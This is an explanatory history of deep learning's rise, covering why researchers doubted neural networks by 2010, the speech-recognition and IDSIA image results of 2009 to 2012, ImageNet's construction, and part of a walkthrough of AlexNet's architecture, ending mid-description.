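# The deep learning breakthrough of 2011 to 2017 and why experts had not predicted it

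## Neural networks and why most researchers had set them aside by 2010

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning, in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It uses neural networks, which are functions built from layers of simple units, and "deep" means there are many layers. Between 2011 and 2017, neural networks went from a method most researchers had set aside to the leading method for recognising images and speech, translating text and playing board games. Few leading experts had expected this, and some who knew the relevant mathematics thought it ruled out such progress. Years later, Sejnowski (2020) wrote in *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence* that the results should not be possible according to theories about how many examples a learner needs and about minimising functions with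 many valleys.

The doubts that people held in 2010 were mostly technical, and they make sense only to someone who knows how the method works.

### How a network computes and learns

A unit in a neural network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gives the total input to unit j as x_j = Σ y_i w_ji, where y_i is the output of unit i in the layer below and w_ji is the weight on the connection between them. The unit's output is y_j = 1/(1 + e^(−x_j)), a curve called the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Each unit also has a bias, an adjustable number that shifts the point at which it switches on. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the bottom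 layer holds the brightness of every pixel and the top layer has ten units, one per digit. The layers in between, called hidden layers, hold intermediate measurements defined by the weights. Without the curve, the network would reduce to one weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing.

Training starts from small random weights. The program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and scores the difference as an error, E. Rumelhart and colleagues defined E as half the squared difference, summed over all output units and all examples. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers E, by the rule Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w. The derivative ∂E/∂w is the rate at which E changes as the weight increases, and ε sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch of examples for each step instead of all of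 them.

That derivative is hard to find for a weight several layers down. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to get all the derivatives from one pass forward and one pass back through the network, whereas nudging each weight in turn to measure its effect would take a separate run for every weight. Suppose an output unit gives 0.8 where the right answer is 1. The error changes with that output at the rate 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The slope of the sigmoid there is y(1 − y) = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the error changes with the unit's total input at the rate −0.2 × 0.16 = −0.032. If the signal coming in along some connection was 0.5, the derivative for that connection's weight is −0.032 × 0.5 = −0.016, so gradient descent raises the weight slightly. For a unit one layer down, the program takes each unit it feeds, multiplies that unit's figure (−0.032 in this case) by the connecting weight, and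 adds up the products. The sum takes the place of −0.2 when the program repeats the calculation for the lower unit.

The 1986 paper was exciting because it showed a network building its own features in its hidden layers. Rumelhart and colleagues took two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, and wrote them out as 104 facts of the form "person, relationship, person". They trained a network on 100 of the facts, and it then gave the right answer for the other four. The input had a separate unit for each person and carried no information about nationality or generation. Yet after training, one hidden unit separated the English from the Italians, another encoded the generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

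Four test cases are too few for a reliable measurement, but they illustrate the distinction between training error and test error, which is central to the rest of the subject. Training error is the rate of mistakes on the examples used in training, and test error is the rate on examples held back from it. Generalisation is performance on new examples drawn from the same source. A program could reach zero training error by storing a table of the answers and still be useless on anything new. Overfitting is a less extreme version of this problem, in which the program fits accidental features of the training examples, such as a smudge shared by one writer's sevens, and so does worse on new ones. Researchers commonly feared that a network with many parameters and few training examples could easily overfit, and a formal theory supported this fear.

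Figures in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* (LeCun, 2007) show that a network's test error can fall while its training error rises. One network was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. It got every training digit right and 0.60% of the test digits wrong. When the researchers added distorted copies of the training digits, the training error rose to 0.23% and the test error fell to 0.39%.

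### Convolutional networks and the digit readers

A network in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer below takes no account of how the pixels in a picture are arranged. If someone scrambled the pixels of all the images in the same way, the network would learn exactly as well. Convolutional networks build in a little knowledge about pictures. *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) gives the dimensions of one, LeNet-5, which reads a digit in an image of 32 × 32 pixels. The first layer slides six small filters across the image, each a 5 × 5 grid of weights. At each position the program multiplies the 25 pixels by the 25 weights, adds a bias and applies the curve. Each filter thus produces a 28 × 28 map of where its feature occurs, perhaps a short stroke at a particular slant. A pooling layer then replaces each 2 × 2 block of the map with a single summary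 value, so that a shift of one pixel matters less. A second round of filters looks for combinations of the first features and produces sixteen 10 × 10 maps, which another pooling layer shrinks. Two more layers lead to ten outputs. Backpropagation adjusts all the filters together to reduce a single error.

With shared weights, six filters and their biases have 156 parameters, whereas a layer of the same size with a separate weight from every pixel to every unit would need about 4.8 million. Sharing also lets a filter that detects a stroke in one corner detect it everywhere, so when the digit moves, the feature map moves with it.

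Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron alternated detecting and pooling layers, a layout he took from studies of the visual cortex. Yann LeCun, who had spent a year with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto before moving to Bell Labs in 1988, used backpropagation to train a network with this layout. By the mid-1990s banks were using his system to read cheques. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes the journalist Cade Metz's estimate that at one point it read more than 10 percent of all cheques deposited in the United States.

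Sceptics in 2010 had to concede that neural networks worked on small, centred, black-and-white characters, but they could point out that attempts on larger and more complicated images had gone badly.

### The method that held the field

Most researchers working with photographs used a pipeline in which people designed the measurements and a program learned only the last step.

The program first picks out many small patches, either at points that stand out or on a dense grid. A popular way to describe a patch was SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which David Lowe had designed. SIFT finds the direction and strength of the change in brightness at each pixel, divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid of cells, and tallies the changes in each cell under eight directions. This gives a list of 16 × 8 = 128 numbers. Lowe used changes in brightness rather than brightness itself so that the list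 would change little when the lighting did. Patches that look different, such as a piece of wheel rim and a patch of brick, produce different lists.

The bicycle photograph is now represented by hundreds or thousands of these lists. The number varies between photographs, but a classifier needs an input of fixed length. Researchers therefore sorted the patches from many training images into, say, 1,000 groups of similar appearance, which they called visual words. For a new photograph, the program matches each patch to the nearest word and counts the matches for each word. The bicycle photograph becomes 1,000 counts, which are high for words that look like spokes and thin tubes, but most of the information about where things were is lost. A refinement, the Fisher vector, also records how the patches differ from the typical member of each group. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional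 Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) named classifiers trained on Fisher vectors as the rivals to their own network, now known as AlexNet.

A support vector machine then makes the decision. It treats the 1,000 counts as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions and searches for the boundary that separates training photographs with bicycles from those without by the widest possible margin. In its general form, the machine computes f(x) = b + Σ α_i K(x, x_i), where the x_i are training examples, K is a fixed measure of similarity called the kernel, and training sets the coefficients α_i and the constant b. The machine classifies a new photograph as containing a bicycle if f(x) is positive. This is the first stage that uses the labels. If the SIFT counts have already discarded what distinguishes a bicycle from a wheelchair, training the classifier cannot recover it.

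This approach was sensible because it used what people knew about images and needed little labelled data. Bengio and LeCun, who wanted the field to abandon it, acknowledged that it often brought quick progress on a specific task.

### The technical reasons for doubt

One objection to deep networks is that the error signal can nearly vanish during backpropagation. At each layer the signal is multiplied by a weight and by the slope of the sigmoid, y(1 − y), where y is the unit's output. The slope is never more than 0.25, which it reaches at y = 0.5. Along a single path through eight layers, with every weight equal to 1 and every slope at its maximum, the signal shrinks to 0.25^8 = 1/65,536 of its original size. With outputs of 0.9, the slope is 0.09 and the signal shrinks to about four parts in a billion. The bottom layers' weights then barely change from their random starting values, and the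 layers above receive inputs computed with those weights.

In *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, Hochreiter analysed this for recurrent networks, whose outputs return as inputs at the next moment in time. The analysis also applies to layered networks because, as Rumelhart and colleagues had pointed out, a recurrent network running for several steps is equivalent to a layered network with one layer per step. On any one path, the signal shrinks whenever the weights are below 4 in size, and weights normally start far below that; in one experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues had drawn theirs from between −0.3 and 0.3. Making the weights larger does not help in the end, because large weights push the units onto the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the slope falls towards zero faster than the weight grows. A larger step size does not help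 either, because it magnifies the changes in the top and bottom layers alike. The single-path figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a layer has many units and the signals along different paths can add up.

Hochreiter tested the effect of this loss with a task in which a network had to read a sequence and reproduce its first symbol at the end. One standard gradient method succeeded in up to 78% of trials with a gap of four steps, but never with a gap of ten, even after more than 5 million training sequences. Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a network called Long Short-Term Memory, in which special units pass the error back without loss. It succeeded every time with a gap of 100 steps, after about 5,000 sequences. Recurrent networks therefore had a remedy by the late 1990s, though it meant changing their design.

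The second worry was that gradient descent would stop at a bad solution. The error can be pictured as height over a landscape whose coordinates are the weights. For a support vector machine with the usual error measures, this landscape is convex, like a single bowl, so every way down leads to the best solution, and two laboratories with the same data get the same answer. Neural networks have no such guarantee. LeCun illustrated this with a network of one input, one hidden unit and one output, trained to return 0.5 for 0.5 and −0.5 for −0.5. If the curve is symmetrical about zero, flipping the sign of both weights leaves the function unchanged, so good solutions come in pairs. Halfway between the two solutions in a pair, both weights are zero, so the output is always zero and the error is higher. The landscape therefore cannot be a single bowl, which has no higher ground between two lowest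 points. Larger networks might have any number of valleys, most of them bad, and gradient descent stops in whichever one it enters.

Rumelhart and colleagues wrote in 1986 that their networks "very rarely" got stuck in a local minimum much worse than the best one. They had met the problem only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few connections created paths around the barriers. LeCun said much the same in 2007. He reported that small networks were unreliable while large ones gave very consistent results, and he advised making the network much larger than necessary and then restraining it. But this advice conflicted with the fear of overfitting, which called for fewer parameters. In the same year, Bengio and LeCun wrote that deep networks starting from random weights still appeared to get trapped often in poor minima or on plateaus. Convolutional networks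 were a notable exception, for which they had no definite explanation.

Some of these traps may have been only flat regions where training slowed. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) studied why gradient descent from random weights did so poorly. Because the sigmoid's outputs do not average zero, they can drive the top hidden layer into saturation, the flat part of the sigmoid curve. Glorot and Bengio found that saturated units could escape by themselves, but slowly, and that this explained the plateaus sometimes seen during training. A researcher who stopped training during a plateau would reasonably have concluded that the network was stuck.

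By comparison, convex methods looked very good. A support vector machine had a single optimum, few settings to tune, and theorems that bounded its error on new data. Other theorems showed that with a suitable kernel it could approximate any function. LeCun complained of an epidemic of "convexivitis" at NIPS, the main machine learning conference, where people treated convexity as a virtue in itself. He argued that speech and handwriting researchers had long used non-convex methods because they worked better, and that "when empirical evidence and theory disagree, the theory is wrong." This argument is fair, but it persuades only people who accept that the evidence exists, and there was little evidence on the problems most vision researchers cared about.

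Researchers had set neural networks aside partly because datasets were small. Caltech 101, a standard collection for object recognition, had about 9,000 images in 101 categories, or roughly 90 per category. A network had to learn both its features and its classifier from these images, while the standard pipeline used hand-designed features and had to learn only the classifier. Even on MNIST, where examples were plentiful, researchers had little reason to switch to ordinary networks. Bengio and LeCun list test errors of 1.60% for a network with one hidden layer, 1.53% for two hidden layers, and 1.40% for a support vector machine with a standard kernel. Convolutional networks did clearly better, at 0.70% to 0.80%, but computer vision researchers regarded MNIST as a toy problem.

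### A marginal subject

First-hand accounts agree that neural networks had a poor reputation in these years. The computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik, a self-described sceptic, remembered an inside joke that having "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chance of acceptance at NIPS. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, took Princeton's artificial intelligence course in the autumn of 2008. The course covered neural networks in a lecture towards the end of the semester, and the lecture and textbook left him with the impression that they "had become a backwater".

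Krizhevsky and colleagues write that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so "provided no insight into how to design a vision system". Krizhevsky's group were allies of LeCun, one of them his former mentor, and they do not reproduce the reviews. They also date the rejection to about the time of their own success in 2012, so it is better evidence of how long the attitude lasted than of what researchers thought before 2010. The reasoning they attribute to the reviewers would apply however accurate the program was. If the purpose of the field is to understand how to design a vision system, a program that learns everything from examples contributes little.

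Some people also suspected that the successes depended on Yann LeCun's personal skill. In his 2007 talk, LeCun devoted a slide to the charge that "only Yann can do it". He cited Mike O'Neill as a counterexample, who had posted his own digit-recognising network on a website for programmers.

### Pretraining, and the argument for depth

A few people kept working on neural networks: Hinton in Toronto, LeCun at New York University, Yoshua Bengio in Montréal, and Schmidhuber. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee Whye Teh published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time, at first without labels, instead of starting from random weights. The first layer learns to turn the image into a set of features from which a companion layer can reconstruct the image. Those features become the input to the second layer, which learns to encode them in the same way, and the process repeats for each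 further layer. The researcher then adds an output layer on top and trains the whole network with backpropagation on labelled examples.

This method, called pretraining, was meant to fix the bad starting point. Each layer learns from its own reconstruction error, so it does not depend on a signal that can fade on the way down from the top layer, and the final training starts from weights already fitted to the data. Pretraining could also use unlabelled images, which were far easier to get than labelled ones. On MNIST, a pretrained deep network with no built-in assumption that its inputs were images reached 0.95% error, compared with 1.40% for the support vector machine. The benefit was smaller for convolutional networks, where pretraining the first layer reduced the error from 0.70% to 0.60%.

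Bengio's group then tested which parts of the procedure mattered. Simpler networks that learned to reproduce their own input did about as well as the components Hinton had used, so the details of those components were not essential. Training layer by layer with labels from the start worked less well, probably because each layer discarded information that it did not immediately need but that later layers could have used. The group concluded that pretraining helped mostly by letting the final training start near a better solution. However, the unsupervised methods had little success on the benchmarks that vision researchers followed, and they remained a minority interest.

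The fullest statement of the case for depth before the breakthrough is the 2007 chapter by Bengio and LeCun. They called a method shallow if it has one layer of fixed features or comparisons with a trainable sum on top, a definition that includes support vector machines. They accepted the theorems showing that such a machine can approximate any function, but objected that the theorems do not establish how large the machine has to be. The parity function, for example, determines whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. For 20 bits, a tree of 19 two-input gates computes it in five layers. A two-layer circuit that first lists combinations of bits and then checks whether any of them occurs needs 2^19 combinations, more than half a million, and each further bit doubles the number.

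They also criticized the popular Gaussian kernel, which scores a new image by its closeness, pixel by pixel, to stored training images. They considered a machine that uses it little more than a "souped-up" template matcher. Closeness in pixels is a poor guide to meaning, since a capital U shares more pixels with an O in the same place than with another U a few pixels to one side. The machine therefore needs stored examples for every combination of position, size, slant and thickness, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of ways in which an image can vary. If ten examples covered each of six kinds of distortion, covering them all together would take a million. People could design a better measure of similarity by hand, but they would have to do it again for each new problem. LeCun (2008), in *Deep Learning*, went further, telling a workshop on recognition that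 nobody could build the second layer of features by hand at all.

The argument about size is mathematically sound for parity, and Bengio and LeCun cited general results on circuits that point the same way. It does not show that recognising a bicycle resembles computing parity, or that gradient descent will find the compact deep solution where one exists. For that they had to rely on experiments, chiefly on NORB, a collection of photographs of 50 toys in five categories that LeCun's group had made. In the harder version, each toy appeared at varying positions and sizes on a cluttered background, with 291,600 image pairs for training and different toys in the test set. A support vector machine trained on the raw pixels got 43.3% of the test images wrong, while a convolutional network got 7.2% wrong after about half the training time. When they replaced the network's last layer with a support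 vector machine trained on the features underneath, the error fell to 5.9%. So the support vector machine worked well as a classifier once it had good features, which the network had learned.

A vision researcher in 2010 could accept all of these numbers without changing methods. The comparison used a support vector machine on raw pixels, and hardly anyone recognised photographs that way. The dominant method was a support vector machine on hand-designed features, which Bengio and LeCun had deliberately left out because they wanted to test learning without human labour. The test also covered only five categories of toys, while Bengio and LeCun thought a recogniser should handle thousands of categories.

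## Early results in speech and image recognition, 2009 to 2011

Speech recognition was the first large practical problem on which deep networks succeeded. Between 2009 and 2011, groups at the University of Toronto and Microsoft used a deep network for one part of the standard speech recogniser, and on the hardest test the recogniser made a third fewer errors. In the same years IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, set records in image recognition with networks trained on graphics cards. These results were public before October 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet contest and changed the minds of computer vision researchers.

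### How a speech recogniser worked

Speech recognisers at the time cut a recording into short overlapping frames, one every hundredth of a second, and reduced each frame to a few dozen numbers describing its mix of high and low frequencies. They then searched for the words most likely to have produced that series of frames.

The recognizer used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the product of a sequence of hidden states. Each phone, a single speech sound such as the "k" in "cat", typically has three states, for its beginning, middle and end. The model has a probability for every move from one state to the next and a formula for how likely each state is to produce a given frame. The program multiplies together the probabilities along a path and a score for how plausible the words are as English, then chooses the path with the highest product. The model relies on two unrealistic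 assumptions that keep the search manageable: the next state depends only on the present one, and frames are independent of each other once the states are known.

The formula for frames was a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves: p(x | s) = Σ c_k N(x; μ_k, σ_k). Here x is the frame, s is the state, c_k is the weight of the k-th bell curve, and μ_k and σ_k are its centre and widths. A mixture with enough curves can match any distribution, and researchers had a reliable algorithm for fitting it. But Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, argued that mixtures were inefficient. The right kind of model needs only a few parameters to describe points near the surface of a sphere, while a mixture needs a great many bell curves to cover it. They believed that speech was similar, because a speaker produces it by varying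 a fairly small number of things. Fitting mixtures to several frames at once also helped little, because the bell curves that are quickest to compute work well only on uncorrelated numbers, and neighbouring frames are very alike.

A neural network can do the scoring instead, with the rest of the recogniser unchanged. It reads a window of, say, 11 frames and outputs p(s | x), the probability of each state s given the sound x. The Markov model uses p(x | s), the probability of the sound given the state. By Bayes' rule, p(x | s) = p(s | x) p(x) / p(s), and p(x) is the same for every state, so the program only has to divide each output by how common that state is. Suppose the network gives 0.6 to a silence state that accounts for 30% of all frames, and 0.2 to a "k" state that accounts for 1%. The scores are 0.6/0.3 = 2 and 0.2/0.01 = 20, so the "k" state scores higher.

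Researchers had tried using neural networks with a single hidden layer for speech recognition some twenty years earlier. The gain was too small for the networks to replace Gaussian mixture models, and researchers ended up using them to supply those models with extra inputs.

### From single sounds to telephone calls

In 2009, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton tested a deep network on TIMIT, a small standard speech dataset, in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*. They used 462 speakers for training and 24 for the main test. After pretraining the network, they trained it to classify the middle frame of each short window of speech into one of 183 phone states. Their best network had a phone error rate of 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method they listed. Adding a second hidden layer reduced the error considerably, but when they added layers beyond the fourth, the test error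 stayed between 23% and 24%. A year later, *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, by Dahl and others in the same group, reported an error rate of 20.5% using a different first stage to learn features.

A speech researcher could reasonably have waited for more evidence. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that another team had made a similar gain on TIMIT at about the same time by borrowing established techniques from larger recognisers. They also warned that gains on TIMIT do not necessarily carry over to large vocabularies and uncontrolled recordings.

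At Microsoft, Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011) moved to recordings of people speaking search queries into their phones, with music, accents and other voices in the background. Their network had to distinguish 761 states, which took account of the sounds before and after each speech sound. Trained on 24 hours of speech, it recognised 69.6% of sentences perfectly, compared with 63.8% for the best Gaussian system, so it made errors in 16% fewer sentences.

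Switchboard, a public benchmark of telephone conversations, was a harder test because many laboratories had spent years tuning systems for it. The Gaussian system that Microsoft used for comparison had about 372,000 bell curves, 40 for each of 9,304 states. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) replaced these curves with a network of seven hidden layers. When both systems were trained on the same 309 hours of speech, the network got 18.5% of words wrong, compared with 27.4% for the Gaussian system. Another Gaussian system, which was trained on 2,000 hours, adapted to each speaker and made several passes over each recording, got 18.6% wrong.

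The Microsoft group also measured where the gain came from. A network with one hidden layer and 43.6 million parameters got 29.4% of the words wrong, which was worse than the mixtures. Adding neighbouring frames to its input reduced this to 25.7%. Arranging about the same number of parameters in seven hidden layers reduced it to 19.6%, though most of the last percentage point of that reduction came from more accurate training labels. Bengio and LeCun had argued in 2007 that depth would improve results in this way, and this was an example on a serious task with the number of parameters held nearly constant. Pretraining, which had revived interest in deep networks, contributed less than one percentage point.

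Hinton and colleagues, who came from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, collected the results on large vocabularies in a joint review that appeared in November 2012:

| Task | Hours of training speech | Error with Gaussian mixtures | Error with deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Switchboard | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
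| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% (with more data) | 12.3% |

The gains vary a lot, and the one on broadcast news is modest, but the network outperformed systems that the same companies had built for their own use on every task. *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Seide, 2013) said the method had arguably produced the largest gain from a single technology in the history of the field. Seide was describing his own work, but the Switchboard results make the claim plausible.

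### How much faster graphics cards were

The Toronto group had trained its phone recogniser on a graphics processing unit, or GPU. These chips contain hundreds of small processors that do the same calculation on different numbers at once, which is how they draw the pictures in video games. They suit neural networks because every unit in a layer does the same multiplying and adding. Until 2007, programmers had to write such calculations as a series of drawing operations. That year Nvidia released the first version of CUDA, which let them program its cards in a language resembling C.

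Several groups reported how much faster their programs ran on graphics cards than on ordinary processors. *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (Dean, 2022) cites a nearly twenty-fold improvement by Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung in 2004, and speed-ups of up to 72.6 times by Rajat Raina and colleagues in 2008. Raina's figure is a maximum for certain methods of learning without labels, but it was measured against the best version for an ordinary processor. At IDSIA, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) found in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* that a graphics card ran the forward and backward passes 40 times faster. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported a speed-up of more than 50 times.

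Cireşan's largest network trained for 114.5 hours on a graphics card. At a fortieth of the speed, that single experiment would have taken more than six months, and the settings might still have been wrong.

Understanding AI repeats Hinton's recollection that, at a conference in 2009, he "told a thousand machine-learning researchers they should go and buy Nvidia cards". He then asked Nvidia for a free card, and the company refused.

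### Digits, Chinese characters and traffic signs

A 2010 paper from IDSIA contradicted much of what people believed about training deep networks. Cireşan and colleagues trained a plain network with five hidden layers and no convolution, using ordinary backpropagation from random weights, without pretraining. They knew about vanishing gradients but wondered whether deep networks just needed more training time than anyone had been able to give them. Their activation function also had a maximum slope of 1.14, compared with 0.25 for the sigmoid, which probably kept the gradients from shrinking as much. The network misclassified 0.35% of the MNIST test digits, beating the previous record of 0.39%, set by a pretrained convolutional network.

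The network had 12.1 million weights and only 60,000 training images, or about 200 weights per image, which would normally make it prone to overfitting. To prevent this, the researchers rotated, stretched and warped every digit in new ways before each pass through the data, partly to imitate the tremors of a writer's hand. As a result, they rarely trained the network on the same image twice. They concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

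The group then turned to convolutional networks. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported an error rate of 2.53% on NORB, a set of photographs of toys on which LeCun's group had reached 5.9%. It also reported 19.51% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. By February 2012, in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) were averaging the outputs of several networks trained on differently prepared copies of the images. This reduced the CIFAR-10 error to 11.21%, from the previous record of 18.50%. On MNIST, 35 networks together got 0.23% wrong, close to the estimated human rate of 0.2%. On 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, the error fell from 10.01% to 6.5%. Earlier systems for that task had all relied on a separate feature-extraction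 step. Training the network for Chinese characters took days on a graphics card and would have taken more than a year on an ordinary processor.

IDSIA's best-known win came in a German contest to sort photographs of traffic signs into 43 types. In the online first stage, in January 2011, IDSIA's best entry got 98.98% correct and a rival convolutional network got 98.97%, according to the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*. IDSIA's entry was labelled "cnn_hog3", which suggests that it still combined a network with hand-designed features. The final was held later that year at a neural network conference in San Jose. In the benchmark's official table for the final, IDSIA's committee of networks had an error rate of 0.54%, compared with 1.16% for people, 1.69% for the rival network and 3.86% for random forests, a method that takes a vote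 among many decision trees.

The program made fewer than half as many mistakes as people did on the same photographs of traffic signs, but the task was narrow. Every image contained one sign, and the organisers supplied the exact box around it, so the program never had to find a sign in a street scene. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Schmidhuber's own history of the field, describes the result as superhuman but adds that "kids are still much better general pattern recognisers".

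### Faces and cats without labels

In 2012 researchers at Google used thousands of ordinary processors in data centres instead of a few graphics cards. Their software, DistBelief, divided one network among many computers. With it they trained a network about a hundred times larger than earlier ones on unlabelled random frames from YouTube videos. Dean, who led research at Google when he described the experiment, reports that single units nevertheless came to respond to human faces or to cats.

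Hidden units had also learned features in the family-tree experiment of 1986, but the researchers had supplied the right answers. This network had only raw video, so the result was striking evidence that networks could learn meaningful features without being given the right answers. A unit that responds to cats is still some way from a working recogniser, since someone has to find that unit and attach the word "cat" to it.

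The speech results suggested that extra labelled data helped more than extra unlabelled data, although the experiment also encouraged the idea that progress would depend mainly on unlabelled data. When the Microsoft group added more unlabelled recordings to the pretraining for Bing voice search, sentence accuracy rose only from 69.6% to 69.8%. The same amount of extra labelled speech raised it to 71.7%.

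### Why speech researchers moved and vision researchers did not

Speech researchers could test a deep network by replacing one component of their existing system and comparing error rates on the same recordings. The training recipe that Microsoft had developed for voice search also worked unchanged on Switchboard, so its success did not seem to depend on one person's skill, the way critics had said the success of LeCun's networks did.

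To adopt deep networks, vision researchers would have had to discard their whole pipeline, and the image results probably looked too slight to justify that. On MNIST, the 2010 record misclassified only four fewer of the 10,000 test digits than the previous record, and Cireşan's group called the problem almost solved. NORB had only five toys per category for training, and copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights had error rates from 1.72% to 3.69%. On the traffic signs, a simple linear classifier with hand-designed features already got 95.68% right. The CIFAR-10 result was the hardest to dismiss because it involved varied photographs and a large drop in error. But the photographs were only 32 × 32 pixels, and the result was only eight months old in October 2012.

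Cireşan and colleagues wrote in January 2011 that deep hierarchical networks were "by community consensus" among the most promising designs for recognising objects. That can hardly have been the consensus at the main vision conferences, and the final of the traffic-sign competition took place at a conference for people who already worked on neural networks.

Researchers could also accept the speech results in full and still think they were special to speech. Given a recording and its transcript, the old Gaussian recogniser could work out which state each frame belonged to, which produced training labels automatically. At a hundred frames a second, 309 hours of Switchboard comes to about 111 million labelled examples. Caltech 101, an image dataset, had less than a ten-thousandth as many, each checked by a person. Few people in vision thought that a much larger collection would help. Understanding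 AI quotes Fei-Fei Li, who was building one called ImageNet, as saying that before it "people did not believe in data". Support vector machines won the first two contests on her images, in 2010 and 2011, and nobody entered a deep network in either.

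## How AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest

Fei-Fei Li began work on ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. She had already built an image dataset called Caltech 101, checking the pictures herself over a few months, and found that recognition programs did better when trained on larger and more varied collections. The vision scientist Irving Biederman had estimated that an average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object, and Li wanted pictures of all of them. According to Understanding AI, a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far".

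### Building the dataset

Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a tree. A husky, for example, comes under working dogs, which come under dogs, canines and carnivores. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how Li's team found pictures for each noun by sending its synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand results, so the team also searched with the parent category's name added ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and with translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidate pictures per category, but only about one search result in ten matched the category.

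People had to remove the rest. Li and Deng described the original estimate in *Where have we been?*, a talk they gave when the contest ended in 2017. Checking 10,000 candidates for each of 40,000 categories three times, at two pictures a second, would take 19 years without a break. They considered having a program do part of the sorting, but decided that the dataset could then be no better than the program. Then Li heard about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries helped sort the pictures.

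Each worker saw a batch of candidate pictures with the definition of a category and marked the ones that fitted. The team collected more votes for difficult categories, because agreement between two people was less reliable there. If two people out of two said yes, the chance that the picture showed a cat was 97%, but for a Burmese cat it was only 83%. Independent checkers went through 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correct.

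ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories when Li's team published it in 2009. CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, accepted the team's paper for a poster session instead of a talk. By 2012 the collection had grown to about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories.

### What the contest asked

Li started an annual contest in 2010 to get researchers to use the images. Contestants received about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories and 50,000 validation images for choosing their programs' settings. They then ran the programs on at least 100,000 test images without knowing the labels.

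The workers had confirmed only one category for each image, so a program could be marked wrong for correctly naming another object in it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label. Top-5 error is the share of images for which all five guesses miss. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

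Eleven teams entered in 2010. The winners, led by the company NEC, used SIFT and another hand-designed feature with a support vector machine, and had an error of 28.2%. Only four teams entered in 2011, and Xerox's European research centre won with 25.8%. Li wrote in her memoir that "it was time to start wondering if we'd lost" the bet on a large dataset. The winning error had fallen by only 2.4 points, although Xerox had cut its own error by almost 8 points, from the 33.6% that earned it second place in 2010.

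### One photograph through the network

AlexNet takes an input of fixed size. Suppose a photograph of a leopard measures 500 × 375 pixels. The program shrinks it until the shorter side is 256 pixels, cuts out the central 256 × 256 square, and subtracts from each pixel the average value at that position across the training images. It then takes a 224 × 224 patch from the square. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the patch consists of 150,528 numbers. The program does not calculate SIFT or any other hand-designed feature.

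The first convolutional layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in all three colours. The program moves them across the patch four pixels at a time and produces a map of 55 × 55 values for each filter. After training, many filters respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle and spacing, and others to blobs of colour. On the leopard, the edge and stripe filters would respond along the outlines of the spots.

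A pooling layer then keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 window of a map, which shrinks the maps to 27 × 27. The second convolutional layer applies 256 filters to these maps, and another pooling layer shrinks the results to 13 × 13. Three more convolutional layers follow without pooling between them, with 384, 384 and 256 filters. A last pooling layer leaves 256 maps of 6 × 6, or 9,216 numbers. Each number measures how strongly one filter responded to one of 36 coarse regions of the picture.

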